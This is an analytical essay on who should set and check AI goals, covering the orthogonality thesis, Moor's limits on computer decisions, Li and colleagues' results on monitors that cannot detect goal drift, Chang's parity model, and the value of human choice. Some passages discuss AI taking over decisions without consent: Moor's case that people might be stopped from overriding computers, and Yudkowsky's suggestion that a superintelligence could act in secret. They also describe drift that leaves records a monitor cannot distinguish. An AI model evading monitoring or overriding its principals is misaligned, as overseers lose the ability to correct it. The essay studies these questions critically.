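In 2012, the philosopher Nick Bostrom set out the orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence could be combined with more or less any final goal, meaning one that an agent pursues for its own sake. For example, if a programmer reversed the way a chess program scores positions, the program would search just as deeply but use the same skill to lose.

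Experiments show that a trained system can skillfully pursue a goal its designers did not intend. Li and colleagues cite tests in which AI agents learned to navigate an environment that researchers then changed. The agents navigated as well as before, but they headed for things that had merely accompanied the reward in training instead of the intended objective.

Developers can also change a system's preferences on purpose. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) treats the scores a language model gives to options on a menu as a measure of how much it prefers each one. Further training shifted the models' preferences among investment portfolios in a chosen direction. However, relabelling or reordering identical portfolios often changed the scores, so the preferences were not always stable. The study did not test whether such a shift leaves a model's other abilities intact,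 so it illustrates the orthogonality thesis without confirming it.

*Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making* (Dennis, 2020) describes a stronger view that people often combine with the orthogonality thesis. On this view, an AI system is a rational agent that always maximises one fixed goal and never acts to change it, because the change would almost always look like a loss when judged by that goal. People would then have to specify a safe goal correctly before starting the system. Dennis was responding to the philosopher Wolfhart Totschnig, who argued that a general AI might well revise its final goal as its understanding of the world grew. The orthogonality thesis does not depend on whether an AI would do this, because it requires only that becoming more intelligent does not by itself lead every agent to the same goals.

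The thesis is about what is possible, so it does not predict which goals a particular kind of training will produce. A system that learns from vast amounts of human writing may well acquire many human aims. The thesis also has exceptions in extreme cases, because a system cannot pursue a goal too complicated for it to represent. But it does mean that we cannot infer from a system's skill alone that its goals are good.

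### Moor's argument about basic goals

In *Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?*, Moor (1979) reached a similar conclusion, though he expected much more of computers than Weizenbaum did. He distinguished the ability to make a decision from the power to make it, which includes authority. Many people may be able to make a US president's decisions, but only one person at a time has the power to make them.

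Moor thought people should test a computer's ability to make decisions. If a decision has a clearly correct answer, such as which horse will win a race, a long record of results is enough. If the standards are vague, as when a professor grades essays, people have to examine the reasons for each decision. He saw no barrier in principle to a computer passing either kind of test. The early program MYCIN recommended drugs for bacterial infections and could explain its recommendations. In a preliminary evaluation, experts accepted 75% of its recommendations.

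He then rejected three rules that sound sensible:

- *Computers should never make decisions that people want to make.* If a computer's medical decisions saved many more lives, that could outweigh the freedom and pleasure of deciding.
- *Computers should never make decisions that people make more competently.* Some work is so dull or dangerous that it would be better to accept somewhat worse decisions.
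- *Computers should never make decisions that people cannot override.* If computers drove far more safely than people, and accidents soared whenever people took over, it would be better to stop people from taking over.

In each case Moor asked whether following the rule would serve people's goals, and found situations in which it would not. He kept one prohibition, that computers should never decide what our basic goals and values, or the priorities among them, should be. His argument runs roughly as follows:

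1. People should let a computer make a decision if this serves their goals and values better than the alternatives.
2. They can apply this test only if they already have goals and values to apply.
3. Basic goals are the ones with no further goals behind them by which anyone could evaluate them.
4. The test therefore cannot justify letting a computer replace basic goals, and a computer that did so might stop working for people's ends.

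Moor's examples of such a replacement are a computer that promotes the welfare of computers at the expense of humans, and one that treats inconsistency as the mark of good reasoning.

On this argument, the prohibition still holds when the three rules fail because those rules concern only the means to people's goals. But the step about basic goals applies to people as much as to computers. If nothing more basic justifies these goals, nobody can show that people choose them well. Moor separates people from computers with the premise that we want computers "to work for our ends", so critics have objected that the conclusion is true by definition. Moor also excluded any computer that counts as a person. If an AI system had interests that mattered morally, "our ends" might no longer be the only ones to consider.

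Moor expected his prohibition to restrict computers very little, because people rarely change their basic goals. That is plausible for a list such as life, happiness and truth, but much less so for the priorities among them. Planners set such priorities whenever they weigh commuters' time against families' homes in approving a road. A later reply, *Moor's 'Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?'*, argues that nobody can follow his rule, because values are intertwined with how computers make decisions. A screening program, for instance, needs a threshold for recalling patients, and any threshold gives some weight to missed cancers and some to false alarms.

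A weaker form of Moor's rule can meet this objection. People can set the threshold themselves, or let a program set it as long as they can find out what it is and change it. The program can then apply priorities in thousands of cases, and even propose new ones, without having the authority to decide what the priorities should be. But people who do not know that the threshold exists, or what it implies, formally have that authority but cannot exercise it in practice.

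### When a system's record cannot show whether it kept to its goal

Moor's argument concerns who sets a goal. Li and colleagues ask whether anyone can then tell that a system is still pursuing it. They define the goal as whatever standard the principal has set. The system's record is everything the system can read, including its inputs, internal states, outputs and logs. "Drift" means that the goal the system is pursuing has departed from the principal's. A monitor certifies the system only if, in every possible run, it correctly judges whether the system has drifted.

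Two runs may leave the same record even though the system has drifted in only one of them. A monitor that reads only the record must then misjudge one of the runs, however intelligent it is. Similarly, a reader cannot tell an invented reference from a real one without looking it up. About one in 277 biomedical papers in early 2026 contained an invented reference.

A coding agent, for example, might have to update service A, which it reaches through an alias, a name that other software translates into an actual destination. If the alias now leads to service B, but B sends the same replies A would have sent, the agent's logs will look exactly like those of a successful update. An authenticated identity for each service would remove the ambiguity. In general, outside information is enough if, combined with the record, it always determines whether the system has drifted.

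Li and colleagues do not claim that every record is ambiguous in this way. A program that checks mathematical proofs may have all the information it needs in the rules and the proof. A goal does not create ambiguity merely because it comes from outside the system.

Their other result concerns the future. It uses the halting problem, the task of determining whether a given computer program will eventually stop or run for ever. Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no algorithm can do this correctly for every program. Li and colleagues connect the halting problem to goals by constructing a special family of systems:

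1. Take any program, and build a system that runs a simulation of it one instruction at a time.
2. While the simulated program is running, the system does what its principal wants.
3. If the simulated program stops, the system switches permanently to a different goal.
4. The system therefore keeps its goal for ever only if the simulated program never stops.

An algorithm that could always determine whether such a system would keep its goal could also determine whether any program would stop, which Turing showed is impossible. Combining several such algorithms does not help, because the combination is itself an algorithm.

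The theorem shows only that no single method can always finish and give the right answer for every system in a class that includes this family, over an unlimited future. An engineer may still be able to prove that one particular system will keep its goal, or that every system of some simpler design will. The engineer could also run a simulation to check what a system does over any fixed number of steps. Nor does the theorem rule out methods that sometimes return "don't know". Li and colleagues conclude that people should check systems during operation as well as beforehand, and they calculate how far apart the checks may be.

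Neither result shows that a human must do the checking. A program can search the literature for a suspicious reference, and a person who reads only the bibliography cannot verify it any better than a program could. Moor had already remarked that the limit set by the halting problem seems to apply to humans too, and that computers would probably do better than people at judging whether complicated programs stop. Li and colleagues accept that an outside source would need an ability that no algorithm has to overcome this limit, and that showing people have such an ability would take a separate argument.

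Li and colleagues limit their conclusion to AI systems that serve human purposes, and they define such a system's goal as one that only its principal has authority to set. Whether a change of goal counts as drift therefore depends on who made it. If a hospital's board tells its scheduling program to put urgent cases ahead of long waits, the board has revised the goal, but if an intruder makes the same change, the program has drifted. The two results show that a checker may need information from outside the system, but the claim that human judgment is "ineliminable" rests on the premise that the system should serve people.

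### Inferring goals from behaviour

A system might be able to work out what people want better than they can state it, and then nobody would need to tell the system what to aim for. Someone who carries an umbrella when the chance of rain is 30%, but leaves it at home when the chance is 20%, treats getting wet as between 3.3 and 5 times as bad as carrying the umbrella. She may never have thought about this ratio, but an observer can calculate the range from her choices.

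A system that uses inverse reinforcement learning considers many possible goals and gives more weight to those that would explain what it sees people do. Li and colleagues cite research in which a system interacts with people, or treats the goal its designer wrote down only as evidence of what the designer intended. Under explicit assumptions, both methods improve the system's estimate of the goal. A system that had watched the owner of Wiener's bottle factory run his business might have inferred that he wanted to sell bottles as well as make them.

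The economists who separated prediction from judgment accept that the boundary between the two can move. In *Exploring the Impact of Artificial Intelligence*, Agrawal and colleagues note that each time a person overrules a machine, the machine gains an example of human judgment, and that with enough examples prediction could replace judgment. They name three obstacles: some decisions are too rare to provide enough examples, people may keep relevant information private, and workers may sabotage the training of a machine meant to replace them. These obstacles are practical, and better methods or different incentives might overcome them.

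Observing more of a person's behaviour may also fail to show what they want. A man who gambles every night may enjoy it more than anything else he could do with the money, or he may hate it and be unable to stop. Both descriptions can fit every bet he has made. To choose between them, a system needs an assumption about how people fail to act on their goals, or other evidence, such as what he says when he is calm.

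Even if a system could infer people's goals perfectly, people would still be the source of the standard, because an inference about what someone wants is wrong if the person wants something else. The objection therefore does not refute the source-of-standards argument, but it does show that the argument establishes little, since standards can come from people who decide nothing. A city government, for example, could follow its residents' inferred preferences in every detail without ever asking them anything.

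Defenders who argue that people must also keep authority over the goal need to add that goals change. Behaviour is evidence of the values people have acted on so far. In a society that kept slaves, a system that learned from the conduct of those in charge would have concluded that slavery was acceptable, and might have helped to preserve it. Li and colleagues distinguish between clarifying an existing intention, which requires only information, and revising a goal, which requires the principal's authority. A system that could predict a revision would have good reason to suggest it, but the goal would not change until the principal agreed.

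In some cases, people may not yet have a preference for an AI system to infer. *Human Judgment and AI Pricing* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2018) models people who learn what an outcome is worth to them only by experiencing it. A system might still predict their reaction from the experience of similar people, so the lack of a preference makes it harder, but not necessarily impossible, to work out what they would value.

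### Whether a system could discover the right goals

Moral realism is the view that some moral claims are true regardless of what anyone thinks. If it is correct, a system that reasons better than people might discover which goals are worth pursuing, much as it might discover a theorem, and people would not be the source of the standard for judging goals.

The idea that reason can evaluate ends has a long history. Samuel Clarke and other rationalists whom Hume opposed held that moral principles are requirements of reason. *A Critique of Instrumental Reason in Economics* explains how the twentieth-century philosopher Max Horkheimer contrasted "subjective" reason, which people use to find means to ends they take for granted, with "objective" reason, which they use to consider what preferences they ought to hold.

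The objection exposes a gap in Moor's argument. Basic goals may serve no further goals, but if there are moral facts, people could use them to evaluate basic goals. Hume's case against the rationalists does not clearly fill this gap. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, one of Hume's main arguments against them seems to need the premise that moral judgments can move people to act without the help of any other passion, a premise Hume does not support.

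Some defenders of the source-of-standards argument reply that knowing what is right is different from wanting to do it. A system might know that suffering is bad, as it knows the boiling point of water, and still pursue a goal such as filling the world with bottles. This reply works unless moral knowledge necessarily motivates everyone who has it, as some realists believe. It shows that a capable system might not act on the moral facts, but not whether people should defer to a system that does.

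A better reply is that people could not check a moral discovery the way they check a mathematical proof. When a program produces a proof, another program can check each step against rules that mathematicians already accept. Ethics has no comparable set of agreed rules. If a system produced the claim that people ought to abandon something they value deeply, they would have to examine the reasons for it, as Moor recommends wherever standards are vague. They would adopt the new goal themselves if they found the reasons convincing, and otherwise could accept it only on trust.

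It might even become reasonable to take an AI system's word on moral questions. If people had repeatedly rejected a system's moral claims at first and accepted them after long reflection, they would have some evidence that its next claim was also right. The reply therefore shows only that people have to assess a system's moral claims until it has a record that justifies trusting it.

If moral realism is true, and people could confirm that a system reliably identifies the moral facts, the source-of-standards argument fails for moral goals. It would still apply to choices that morality leaves open, such as whether a town should build a swimming pool or a concert hall. Defenders who want people to keep authority over moral goals too would need another argument, such as the right to decide.

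### Confused and conflicting goals

People may also be a poor source of standards. Price and Vold, two Cambridge philosophers, write that people are "confused and conflicted" about their ideals, and that communities disagree. People also fall well short of the ideals they hold, ignoring the suffering of strangers and favouring their own groups. Price and Vold therefore want powerful machines to be ethically as well as cognitively superhuman, and conclude that machines with general intelligence will need moral authority too.

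People can supply ideals that they fail to live up to. Price and Vold describe human conduct as poor "by the standards we want the machines to aim for", which are standards that people hold. A system that met them better than people do would still have got them from people. It would not need moral authority either, since it could behave well while pursuing goals that people had set, and advise them on how to improve those goals.

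Conflict between people over goals is a harder problem. Price and Vold imagine an AI that allocates a health system's resources more fairly and efficiently than humans can. Suppose the budget can give 60 patients one extra year of life each, or 25 other patients three extra years each. The first plan helps more people, while the second adds more years of life, 75 rather than 60. Even if the AI could forecast both results perfectly, doctors, patients and taxpayers could still disagree about which plan is fairer.

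AI could narrow such disputes. Some people may favour a plan only because they misjudge its effects, and would change their minds given a reliable forecast. Hill (2026), in *Executive Judgement in AI-Mediated Decision-Making Environments*, argues that AI may relax some of the limits Simon identified in human decision-making, such as limited computation, without settling which objectives to choose. He draws attention to whose objectives define an evaluation and who can challenge its premises.

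A system that tried to settle the rest of the dispute itself would need a rule for combining people's goals. It might count everyone equally, give priority to the worst off, or choose the plan with the fewest strong opponents. Each rule is itself a standard, and asking people which rule they prefer only raises the question of how to combine their answers, which is the regress Simon described. Societies end it with elections, courts and budgets, whose results most people accept even when they would have chosen differently. Conflict is therefore a reason to have a procedure that people recognise, and better forecasting does not earn a system that recognition.

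The objection does succeed against anyone who speaks as if humanity had a single set of goals. In practice, a company or government sets a system's goals, and the system affects many people who had no say in them. Li and colleagues leave it to society to judge whether the principal's standard is legitimate. A system could therefore take its goals from people, pass every check against those goals, and still serve its owners at everyone else's expense.

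## Choosing when neither option is better, and the value of choosing for oneself

A person can have conflicting priorities for her own life, just as doctors, patients and taxpayers can disagree about a health budget. The philosopher Ruth Chang argues that in some such choices no option is best until somebody commits to one, so even a perfect forecaster could not find the answer beforehand. If she is right, people not only supply AI systems with standards they already hold but also create part of the standard by choosing. Other philosophers defend human choice because choosing can be worth something to a person even when somebody else would choose better.

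### Hard choices and parity

In *Human in the Loop!*, Chang defines a hard choice as one between options that people can compare, although neither is better and they are not equally good. Typically, each option is better in some respects. She calls such options "on a par". Cherwell's interview with her, *Ruth Chang* (2026), gives the example of choosing between becoming a commercial lawyer and a philosopher. A choice can feel hard without being hard in this sense, as when someone knows she ought to end a relationship but cannot bring herself to do it.

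Chang calls two options incommensurable if no common unit measures both. That alone does not make a choice hard. Goodman (2021), in *Hard Choices and Hard Limits for Artificial Intelligence*, points out that no unit measures the enjoyment of both watching television and falling in love, yet people need not struggle to choose between them. Options are incomparable if nobody can compare them at all. Chang proposes parity as a fourth possible result of a comparison, alongside better, worse and equally good.

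Her main evidence is the small-improvement argument, which Goodman explains with desserts. With two careers and a small pay rise, it runs as follows:

1. A student who has thought carefully judges that a career in law would be neither better nor worse for her than a career in philosophy.
2. The legal career with an extra £500 a year would be better than the same career without it.
3. The legal career with the extra £500 is still not better than the career in philosophy.
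4. If law and philosophy had been equally good, anything better than law would also have been better than philosophy, and the £500 would have settled the matter.
5. Therefore law is not better than philosophy, worse than it or equally good.

Adding a penny to one of two £20 notes, by contrast, makes it the better choice. The argument also implies that no single score for each career can represent the student's judgments. If the scores were equal, the pay rise would make one career better, and if they were unequal, one career would have been better before the rise.

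The argument rules out the three familiar relations, but does not show that the careers are comparable. Chang defends comparability separately, by imagining a legal career so miserable that it is clearly worse than philosophy, then improving it in tiny steps until it matches the one on offer. The miserable career is comparable with philosophy, and no tiny step seems large enough to make two comparable options incomparable. Critics reply that the same reasoning would prove that no number of grains of sand makes a heap.

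### Committing and drifting

According to Goodman, Chang recognises two sources of reasons. Given reasons come from facts outside a person's will, such as a salary. Will-based reasons come from the person's own act of committing to something. When the given reasons leave law and philosophy on a par, a student choosing between them can commit to the security that law offers, and that commitment can make law the better career for her. Commitment can do this only when the options are on a par. Without that restriction, a cruel person could make cruelty right by committing to it.

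In *Aligning AI with Human Values*, a workshop draft, Chang (2025) distinguishes committing to an option from drifting into it, which means taking it for its merits without standing behind it. Suppose a philosophy department offers the student a post two years into her legal career. If she committed herself to law, she has more reason to stay, but if she drifted into it, the two careers are still on a par and she faces the same choice again. In Chang's view, people make themselves who they are through such commitments.

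The argument for keeping a human in the loop follows from this, because a commitment adds value to an option only if someone actually makes the commitment. A machine might perfectly predict what the student would commit to, but its prediction would not give her the reasons that making the commitment would.

### A system that passes hard choices back

Chang thinks it is too late to forbid machines from making choices for people, since algorithms already determine who qualifies for a mortgage, and she would rather make such systems safe. She objects that their designers leave no room for hard choices. A typical system has three possible outputs: A is better, B is better, or they are equal and a coin toss will do. She would add a fourth that marks the choice as hard.

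The 2025 draft by Chang illustrates this with a firm that uses AI to rank job applicants:

1. The system finds two applicants, Arun and Bing, on a par at the top of the list. Arun is more productive and Bing is a more creative member of a team.
2. It reports a hard choice to the hiring committee, with the details of both.
3. The committee debates the matter and commits the firm to productivity.
4. The system makes the smallest change to the importance of productivity that puts Arun ahead, and keeps its other existing rankings.
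5. It applies the new setting to later applicants.

If the committee merely drifts towards Arun, the system records that he came out ahead but does not change the weight it gives to productivity. If the committee falsely reported a commitment, the system would make mistakes later. For instance, it might rank the slightly more productive Charlie above Delicia when the two are still on a par by the committee's real values.

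Chang accepts that stopping to consult people would make AI too slow for some work, and concludes that AI is unsuited to work full of hard choices. The Oxford Faculty of Law's *The Parity Model* describes her government-funded project to develop the idea. The philosopher Kit Fine is supplying the mathematics, which represents approximate differences in value between options instead of assigning each option its own value.

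Chang's argument is most convincing when the person who chooses also lives with the result, so the hiring example is weaker than the example of the two careers. The student will live with her own commitment, but Bing does not get the job because of a commitment the committee made. Similarly, two judges with different commitments could give similar offenders different sentences. Chang thinks some of this variation is legitimate, because several sentences may be on a par. But it also matters that like cases are treated alike, and a published rule may achieve this better than a new commitment by each judge.

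### Whether hard choices are only ignorance or vagueness

Some philosophers think that either one career is better for the student or the two are exactly equal, and that she doesn't know which is true. This would explain why the pay rise doesn't help her decide. If, for all she knows, law could be worth up to £5,000 a year more or less to her than philosophy, an extra £500 will seldom settle the question.

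Chang replies with cases in which people seem to know everything relevant. Someone who has just tasted a jasmine tea and a rooibos knows how each tastes to her. She may find neither tastier, and still have no favourite if the jasmine is slightly improved. Chang admits these cases are trivial, but asks why careers should be different. The reply is not decisive, because someone can know exactly how two teas taste and still be bad at comparing such different pleasures.

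Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, uses a weightier example from Jean-Paul Sartre, whose student had to choose between joining the Free French forces and caring for his mother. Wang calls any two options "incommensurable" if neither is better and they are not equal. He thinks the student's choice would stay hard even if he could foresee exactly what he would contribute to the war and how his mother would fare. According to Wang, most philosophers who work on the subject agree, though a minority still attribute the difficulty to ignorance. The example shows that knowing the consequences may not be enough, but the student might still not know which of the two duties matters more.

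Another rival view is that "better" is vague, as "bald" is, and that the two careers fall in its borderline region. Chang objects that people may settle a vague case by stipulation, as when they decide whether to call an odd-looking vehicle a bus. No court should decide where a foster child will live by stipulating a convenient meaning for "the child's best interests". But people also refuse to stipulate casually in some clearly vague cases. A patient with a failing brain may be a borderline case of death, and nobody would toss a coin to decide whether she has died when surgeons are waiting to remove her organs. High stakes, rather than parity, could therefore explain the reluctance.

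Chang notes that her design might be useful even if one of these rival views is correct. Passing doubtful cases to a person can make sense whether the doubt comes from ignorance, vagueness or parity. But the views differ on whether a more capable system could make the person unnecessary. If the student is ignorant, the system might discover which career is better. If "better" is vague, there is nothing to discover, but she could let the system draw the line for her. The answer depends on something she alone can do only if the careers are on a par and her commitment creates value.

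### Picking at random, and predicting commitments

A machine facing a hard choice could pick at random. Chang holds that how the options compare never justifies tossing a coin in a hard choice, although something else might, such as a lack of time. Wang disagrees about minor cases. Tossing a coin seems entirely appropriate for someone who finds it hard to choose between Lisbon and Barcelona for a holiday, though it would seem wrong for Sartre's student. Wang adds that a self-driving car that handed every hard choice to its passenger would defeat its own purpose and be dangerous. Random selection is also fast, uses few resources, and may be fairer.

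Even in major choices, the objection has more force than Chang allows. The student could let a machine pick law at random and then commit herself to it, much as parents commit themselves to children whose characters they did not choose. If committing later creates the same value, people need not make the choice themselves, as long as they commit to the result. Chang could answer that someone prepared to accept whichever career comes up has not yet committed to anything. That is true when the machine picks, but the student may have committed herself to law a year later.

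A system might instead learn from the commitments a person has already made. Chang (2021), in *How to prevent AI from taking over the world*, argues that watching behaviour will not reveal values that people create in the course of choosing. Hard choices also make behaviour ambiguous. Wang notes that someone who goes to Lisbon may have preferred it all along, picked it arbitrarily, or found the choice hard and reasoned her way to a preference. Goodman cites psychological research finding that people often form a preference only when asked for one, and that their answers can change depending on whether they choose between two things or put a price on each.

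This makes learning harder, but Chang's own design relies on learning. Once the hiring committee has committed itself to productivity, the system applies that commitment to Charlie and Delicia without asking again. A system could therefore consult people less over time, perhaps only about new conflicts or possible changes of mind. Where a new commitment is needed, a prediction cannot replace it, just as a couple are not married until they say "I do", even if the registrar is certain that they will. But for many hard choices, such as which hotel to book, people may care little about having committed themselves, and a good guess will do.

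Wang doubts that AI systems can make commitments of their own yet, because no known technique lets them revise their objectives as people do. Existing self-modifying systems change within a framework that their designers set. Giving a system more freedom to revise its objectives would also give it more ways to depart from human goals. And even if a system did commit itself to law on the student's behalf, she would not have made the commitment herself.

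### How AI systems handle options that do not rank

Most automated decision-making combines several aims into one score, which always produces a winner or a tie. Wang considers the main alternative, Pareto optimisation, which lists every option that no other option beats on one aim without doing worse on another. This list does not separate hard choices from easy ones. The choice between preventing the Holocaust and having a piece of cake is easy, but both options would be on the list because only the second provides cake.

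The data developers use to teach systems human values have a similar gap. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) points out that developers generally ask people which of two alternatives they prefer and do not let them answer that the two are incomparable.

In the portfolio experiments in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, most models came close to perfect completeness, the property of either preferring one of any two options or being indifferent between them. A model with complete preferences never treats two options as on a par.

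Hosseini, Khanna and Wang (2026), in *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models*, gave four models someone's ranking of single items and asked which of two bundles that person would prefer. Suppose someone ranks an apple first, then a pear, a plum and a fig. The ranking doesn't show whether she would rather have the apple and the fig or the pear and the plum. On almost every such question, all four models chose the bundle that contained the top item, even when that bundle held nothing else and the other held 20 items. They rarely said that they were making an assumption.

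The models correctly identified unknown answers more often when they could select "not enough information" from a list, but the list also led Claude 4.5 Sonnet to select that option when there was an answer. On a different task, GPT-5.2 and an open model tended to label items incomparable when the stated preferences did rank them. Newer models have since replaced those in the study. The experiment tested whether models detect that somebody's preferences are missing, which is different from recognising that two options are on a par.

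*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) describes an experiment in which seven open language models repeatedly compared city populations, the half-lives of atoms, jokes, and groups of people a runaway car might hit. Some of the answers were circular, ranking A above B, B above C and C above A. No single scale could explain these circles, even allowing for random error, and a statistical model with several rankings predicted new answers better than one with a single ranking. This suggests that a language model may behave as if it held several competing rankings, but it does not show that the model can tell when a choice is hard.

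Wang suggests that a system score each option under several reasonable weightings of its aims, and report a hard choice whenever the weightings rank the options differently. Suppose a student is choosing between law, which scores 8 for income and 4 for interest, and philosophy, which scores 4 for income and 8 for interest. The student thinks income could reasonably count for anything from 40% to 60% of the total. Philosophy scores higher at 40% and law scores higher at 60%, so the system would report a hard choice.

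| Option | Score if income counts for 40% | Score if income counts for 60% | Result against philosophy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophy | 6.4 | 5.6 | – |
| Law | 5.6 | 6.4 | Hard choice |
| Law with a small pay rise (income 8.2) | 5.68 | 6.52 | Still a hard choice |
| Law with a large pay rise (income 11) | 6.8 | 8.2 | Law is better |

The small rise improves law under both weightings but does not settle the choice, just as the small-improvement argument requires. Wang has worked out the idea only in theory. It also replaces part of the problem with a new one, because somebody has to decide which weightings are reasonable. With a range of 55% to 60%, for example, law would have been the better option even before the rise.

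### The value of choosing for oneself

Chang's argument covers only options that are on a par. Many people would also like to choose their own homes, friends and careers when an adviser could pick better ones. In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), the philosopher T. M. Scanlon distinguishes three kinds of value that a choice can have for the person who makes it:

- Instrumental value: choosing tends to get people what they want. A diner who picks from the menu usually enjoys the meal more than if the waiter had picked for her.
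- Representative value: the result expresses the chooser's own taste, feelings or judgment. A husband's anniversary present means something partly because he picked it.
- Symbolic value: where adults normally decide for themselves, being allowed to decide marks a person as competent and as an equal.

Better AI most directly threatens the instrumental value of choosing. A program that knew the diner's tastes well enough could order her a meal she would enjoy more. A program could also find a present the wife would like better, but that present would not show what her husband noticed about her. Symbolic value depends partly on custom. Taking the choice of career away from one adult would insult her, but if everybody let a program choose their career, she would not be singled out. People might still feel that the arrangement treated them all as children.

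Scanlon's distinctions explain why people may have reason to want a choice, but they don't show that people must always have one. A patient, for example, has little reason to want her choice of surgical thread to express her personality.

### What people give up to keep a decision

Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2014), in *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, devised an experiment to measure whether people value making a decision beyond what it earns them. This is hard to measure because someone may keep a decision only because she expects to do better that way. A blog outline of an early version of the paper, *Bartling, Fehr, and Herz, “The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights”* (2015), describes the set-up. One participant, the principal, could choose a task and how much effort to put into it, or delegate both choices to an agent with different preferences. She could also set a minimum effort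 for the agent.

At the minimum she set, the principal was indifferent between keeping control of the decision and delegating it. The researchers then measured how much she valued the lottery each option gave her when there was no decision to keep or delegate. Suppose, for illustration, that she valued the lottery from delegating at £14 and the one from keeping control at £12. Since she had been indifferent between the two options, having control must have been worth £2 to her. The large majority of participants valued the right to decide beyond its practical benefit.

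The result might not apply to machines if it reflects a dislike of depending on other people. Ferreira (2024), in *On the roots of the intrinsic value of decision rights*, reports a follow-up in France and Japan that separated three possible motives: independence from others, power and self-reliance. Participants in both countries valued control for its own sake, and self-reliance was the only motive with a significant effect. That motive could also make people reluctant to delegate to a machine, though the experiment did not test this.

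These experiments measure what people want, and people can want things that do them no good. Someone might pay to decide for herself because she is used to doing so or because she overestimates her influence on events. The results therefore support the modest claim that an adviser who counts only the money a person loses by deciding for herself will leave out something most participants were willing to pay for.

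### Choosing to delegate

Someone who freely asks an AI system to choose her career has made a choice, so an argument from the value of choice seems to give no reason to stop her. This objection succeeds against anyone who would forbid people to delegate their own decisions. Letting the system choose need not insult her, since it was her idea, and it may get her a career she enjoys more. Making every decision herself would also leave her less time for the ones she cares about.

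Delegating a choice does not preserve all the value of making it oneself, however. If the husband tells a program to buy the anniversary present, he has chosen the program but not the present. Delegating also protects a person's later choices only if she can reverse it. John Stuart Mill argued that a person cannot use her freedom to sell herself into slavery, because she would give up the freedom that justified letting her decide. An irreversible handover to an AI system raises a similar problem, even if the system treats her well.

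The objection also applies only to decisions that belong to the person who delegates them. When a firm lets a program choose whom to hire, the managers have chosen to delegate but the applicants have not. Whether a majority may delegate decisions for everyone is a question of collective self-government, which involves more than the value of choice to each person.

### Whether a perfectly aligned superintelligence would leave room for choice

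The journalist Sigal Samuel asked in a December 2025 Vox article, *The 2,000-year-old debate that reveals AI’s biggest problem*, whether people should want a superintelligence even if its values were perfectly good, since it might leave no room for human choice. She took the question from a story in the Talmud. Rabbi Eliezer proves by miracles, and finally by a voice from heaven, that he is right about a point of law. Rabbi Yoshua answers that the law is "not in heaven", and the majority of the sages overrule Eliezer.

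Samuel put the question to two AI researchers who share the rabbis' names. Eliezer Yudkowsky, better known for warning that superintelligent AI will probably kill everyone, wants people to build it once they know how to do so safely. He wants it to work out what every living person would want if they knew everything it knew, an idea he calls coherent extrapolated volition. He was broadly comfortable with letting the AI decide whether to drop a bomb, if about 80% of humanity would be about 80% consistent in what they would want. He suggested it might even act in secret, so that nobody would have to decide whether to obey it.

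Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern AI, sided with the other rabbi. He said that even a godlike intelligence should not decide for people what they want, because human values come from emotion and compassion as well as reason: "It is not an external truth. It is our truth." Knowing about Yudkowsky's proposal did not change his mind. Chang, whom Samuel also interviewed, called letting AI make most of our important decisions "a terrible idea". She feared that people would lose their sensitivity to what matters if machines made all the choices. She accepted that a system built to her design would often give no answer to important questions, and said that people should want this.

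On Chang's account, perfect knowledge would not tell the student whether to choose law or philosophy. This leaves a gap in Yudkowsky's proposal, because there may be no fact about what a fully informed version of her would want until she commits herself. The proposal works better where more knowledge would bring people to agree, for example on how to stop an epidemic. His 80% threshold might also keep the system from acting where people would still disagree. But Samuel points out that it could let a large majority permanently override a minority that has no way to escape.

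If people value choosing for themselves, a system that left them no room to do so would not be perfectly aligned with their values. A well-aligned system might prevent wars and cure diseases but leave careers, marriages and town plans to the people concerned, much as the philosopher John Hick thought that God keeps some distance from human affairs so that people can develop their own characters. Perfect alignment would then protect human choice, but only as long as the system continued to allow it. If the system had the power to withdraw that freedom, people could not stop it.

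## Deciding when enough has been done and when to check

The claim that human judgment remains necessary applies to deciding when to stop work, as well as to choosing goals and options. Most work has no natural end, since an engineer can always test a design again and a lawyer can always reread a contract. Facts can show how likely another check is to find a mistake and how much time or money it will take. Whether the check is worth doing also depends on how much the mistake matters to somebody.

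Some tasks have a definite end. *Search as Computation Allocation* (Tuisov, 2026) models programs that gather information before they answer. Such a program may have a fixed budget, be penalized for each step, or have to continue until it can prove its answer correct. A route planner that has proved no shorter route exists can stop looking. But someone still has to decide whether the task calls for a proof, because a driver waiting at a junction may prefer a good route now to the shortest one in ten minutes.

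### The stopping rule

Stigler (1961), in *The Economics of Information*, studied buyers who search among sellers for a low price. He concluded that a buyer should keep searching until the cost of approaching another seller equals the expected saving. Suppose half the sellers charge $2 and half charge $3. A buyer who approaches one seller can expect to pay $2.50, and one who approaches two can expect a best price of $2.25. Each additional seller saves half as much as the one before. If each visit costs $1, someone buying a single item should stop at the first seller, while someone buying ten should plan to visit three.

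The same rule applies to an AI system that checks a product for flaws. Suppose each round of checking costs $60, and round *n* finds a serious flaw with probability 0.4 × 0.5^(*n* − 1). The expected gain from a round is this probability times what the flaw would cost the principal.

| Round | Chance of finding a flaw | Expected gain if a flaw costs $1,000 | Expected gain if a flaw costs $100,000 |
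|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | $400 | $40,000 |
| 3 | 10% | $100 | $10,000 |
| 4 | 5% | $50 | $5,000 |
| 10 | 0.078% | $0.78 | $78 |
| 11 | 0.039% | $0.39 | $39 |

A principal who would lose $1,000 should stop after 3 rounds, because the fourth costs $60 and saves only $50 on average. One who would lose $100,000 should stop after 10, even though the system is equally capable in both cases. Lowering the cost to $30 a round does not remove the difference, since the two principals would then stop after 4 and 11 rounds.

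Looking only one round ahead works here because each round finds less than the one before. *Learning When to Think* (2026) shows that, in general, stopping now should be compared with the best result of continuing for any number of rounds. For example, a round spent building test equipment may find nothing but make the next round much more productive. Tuisov adds that information is useful only if it could change the decision. More checking is a waste of money if a company is going to launch its product whatever the checks find and won't fix anything first.

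### Satisficing

Simon (1978) objected in his Nobel lecture that Stigler's rule requires people to estimate the costs and returns of further search in a situation that is already too complicated for them. The Milwaukee officials he had studied as a student could not balance spending on playground maintenance against spending on play supervision, because they had no measure of what an extra dollar would achieve in either.

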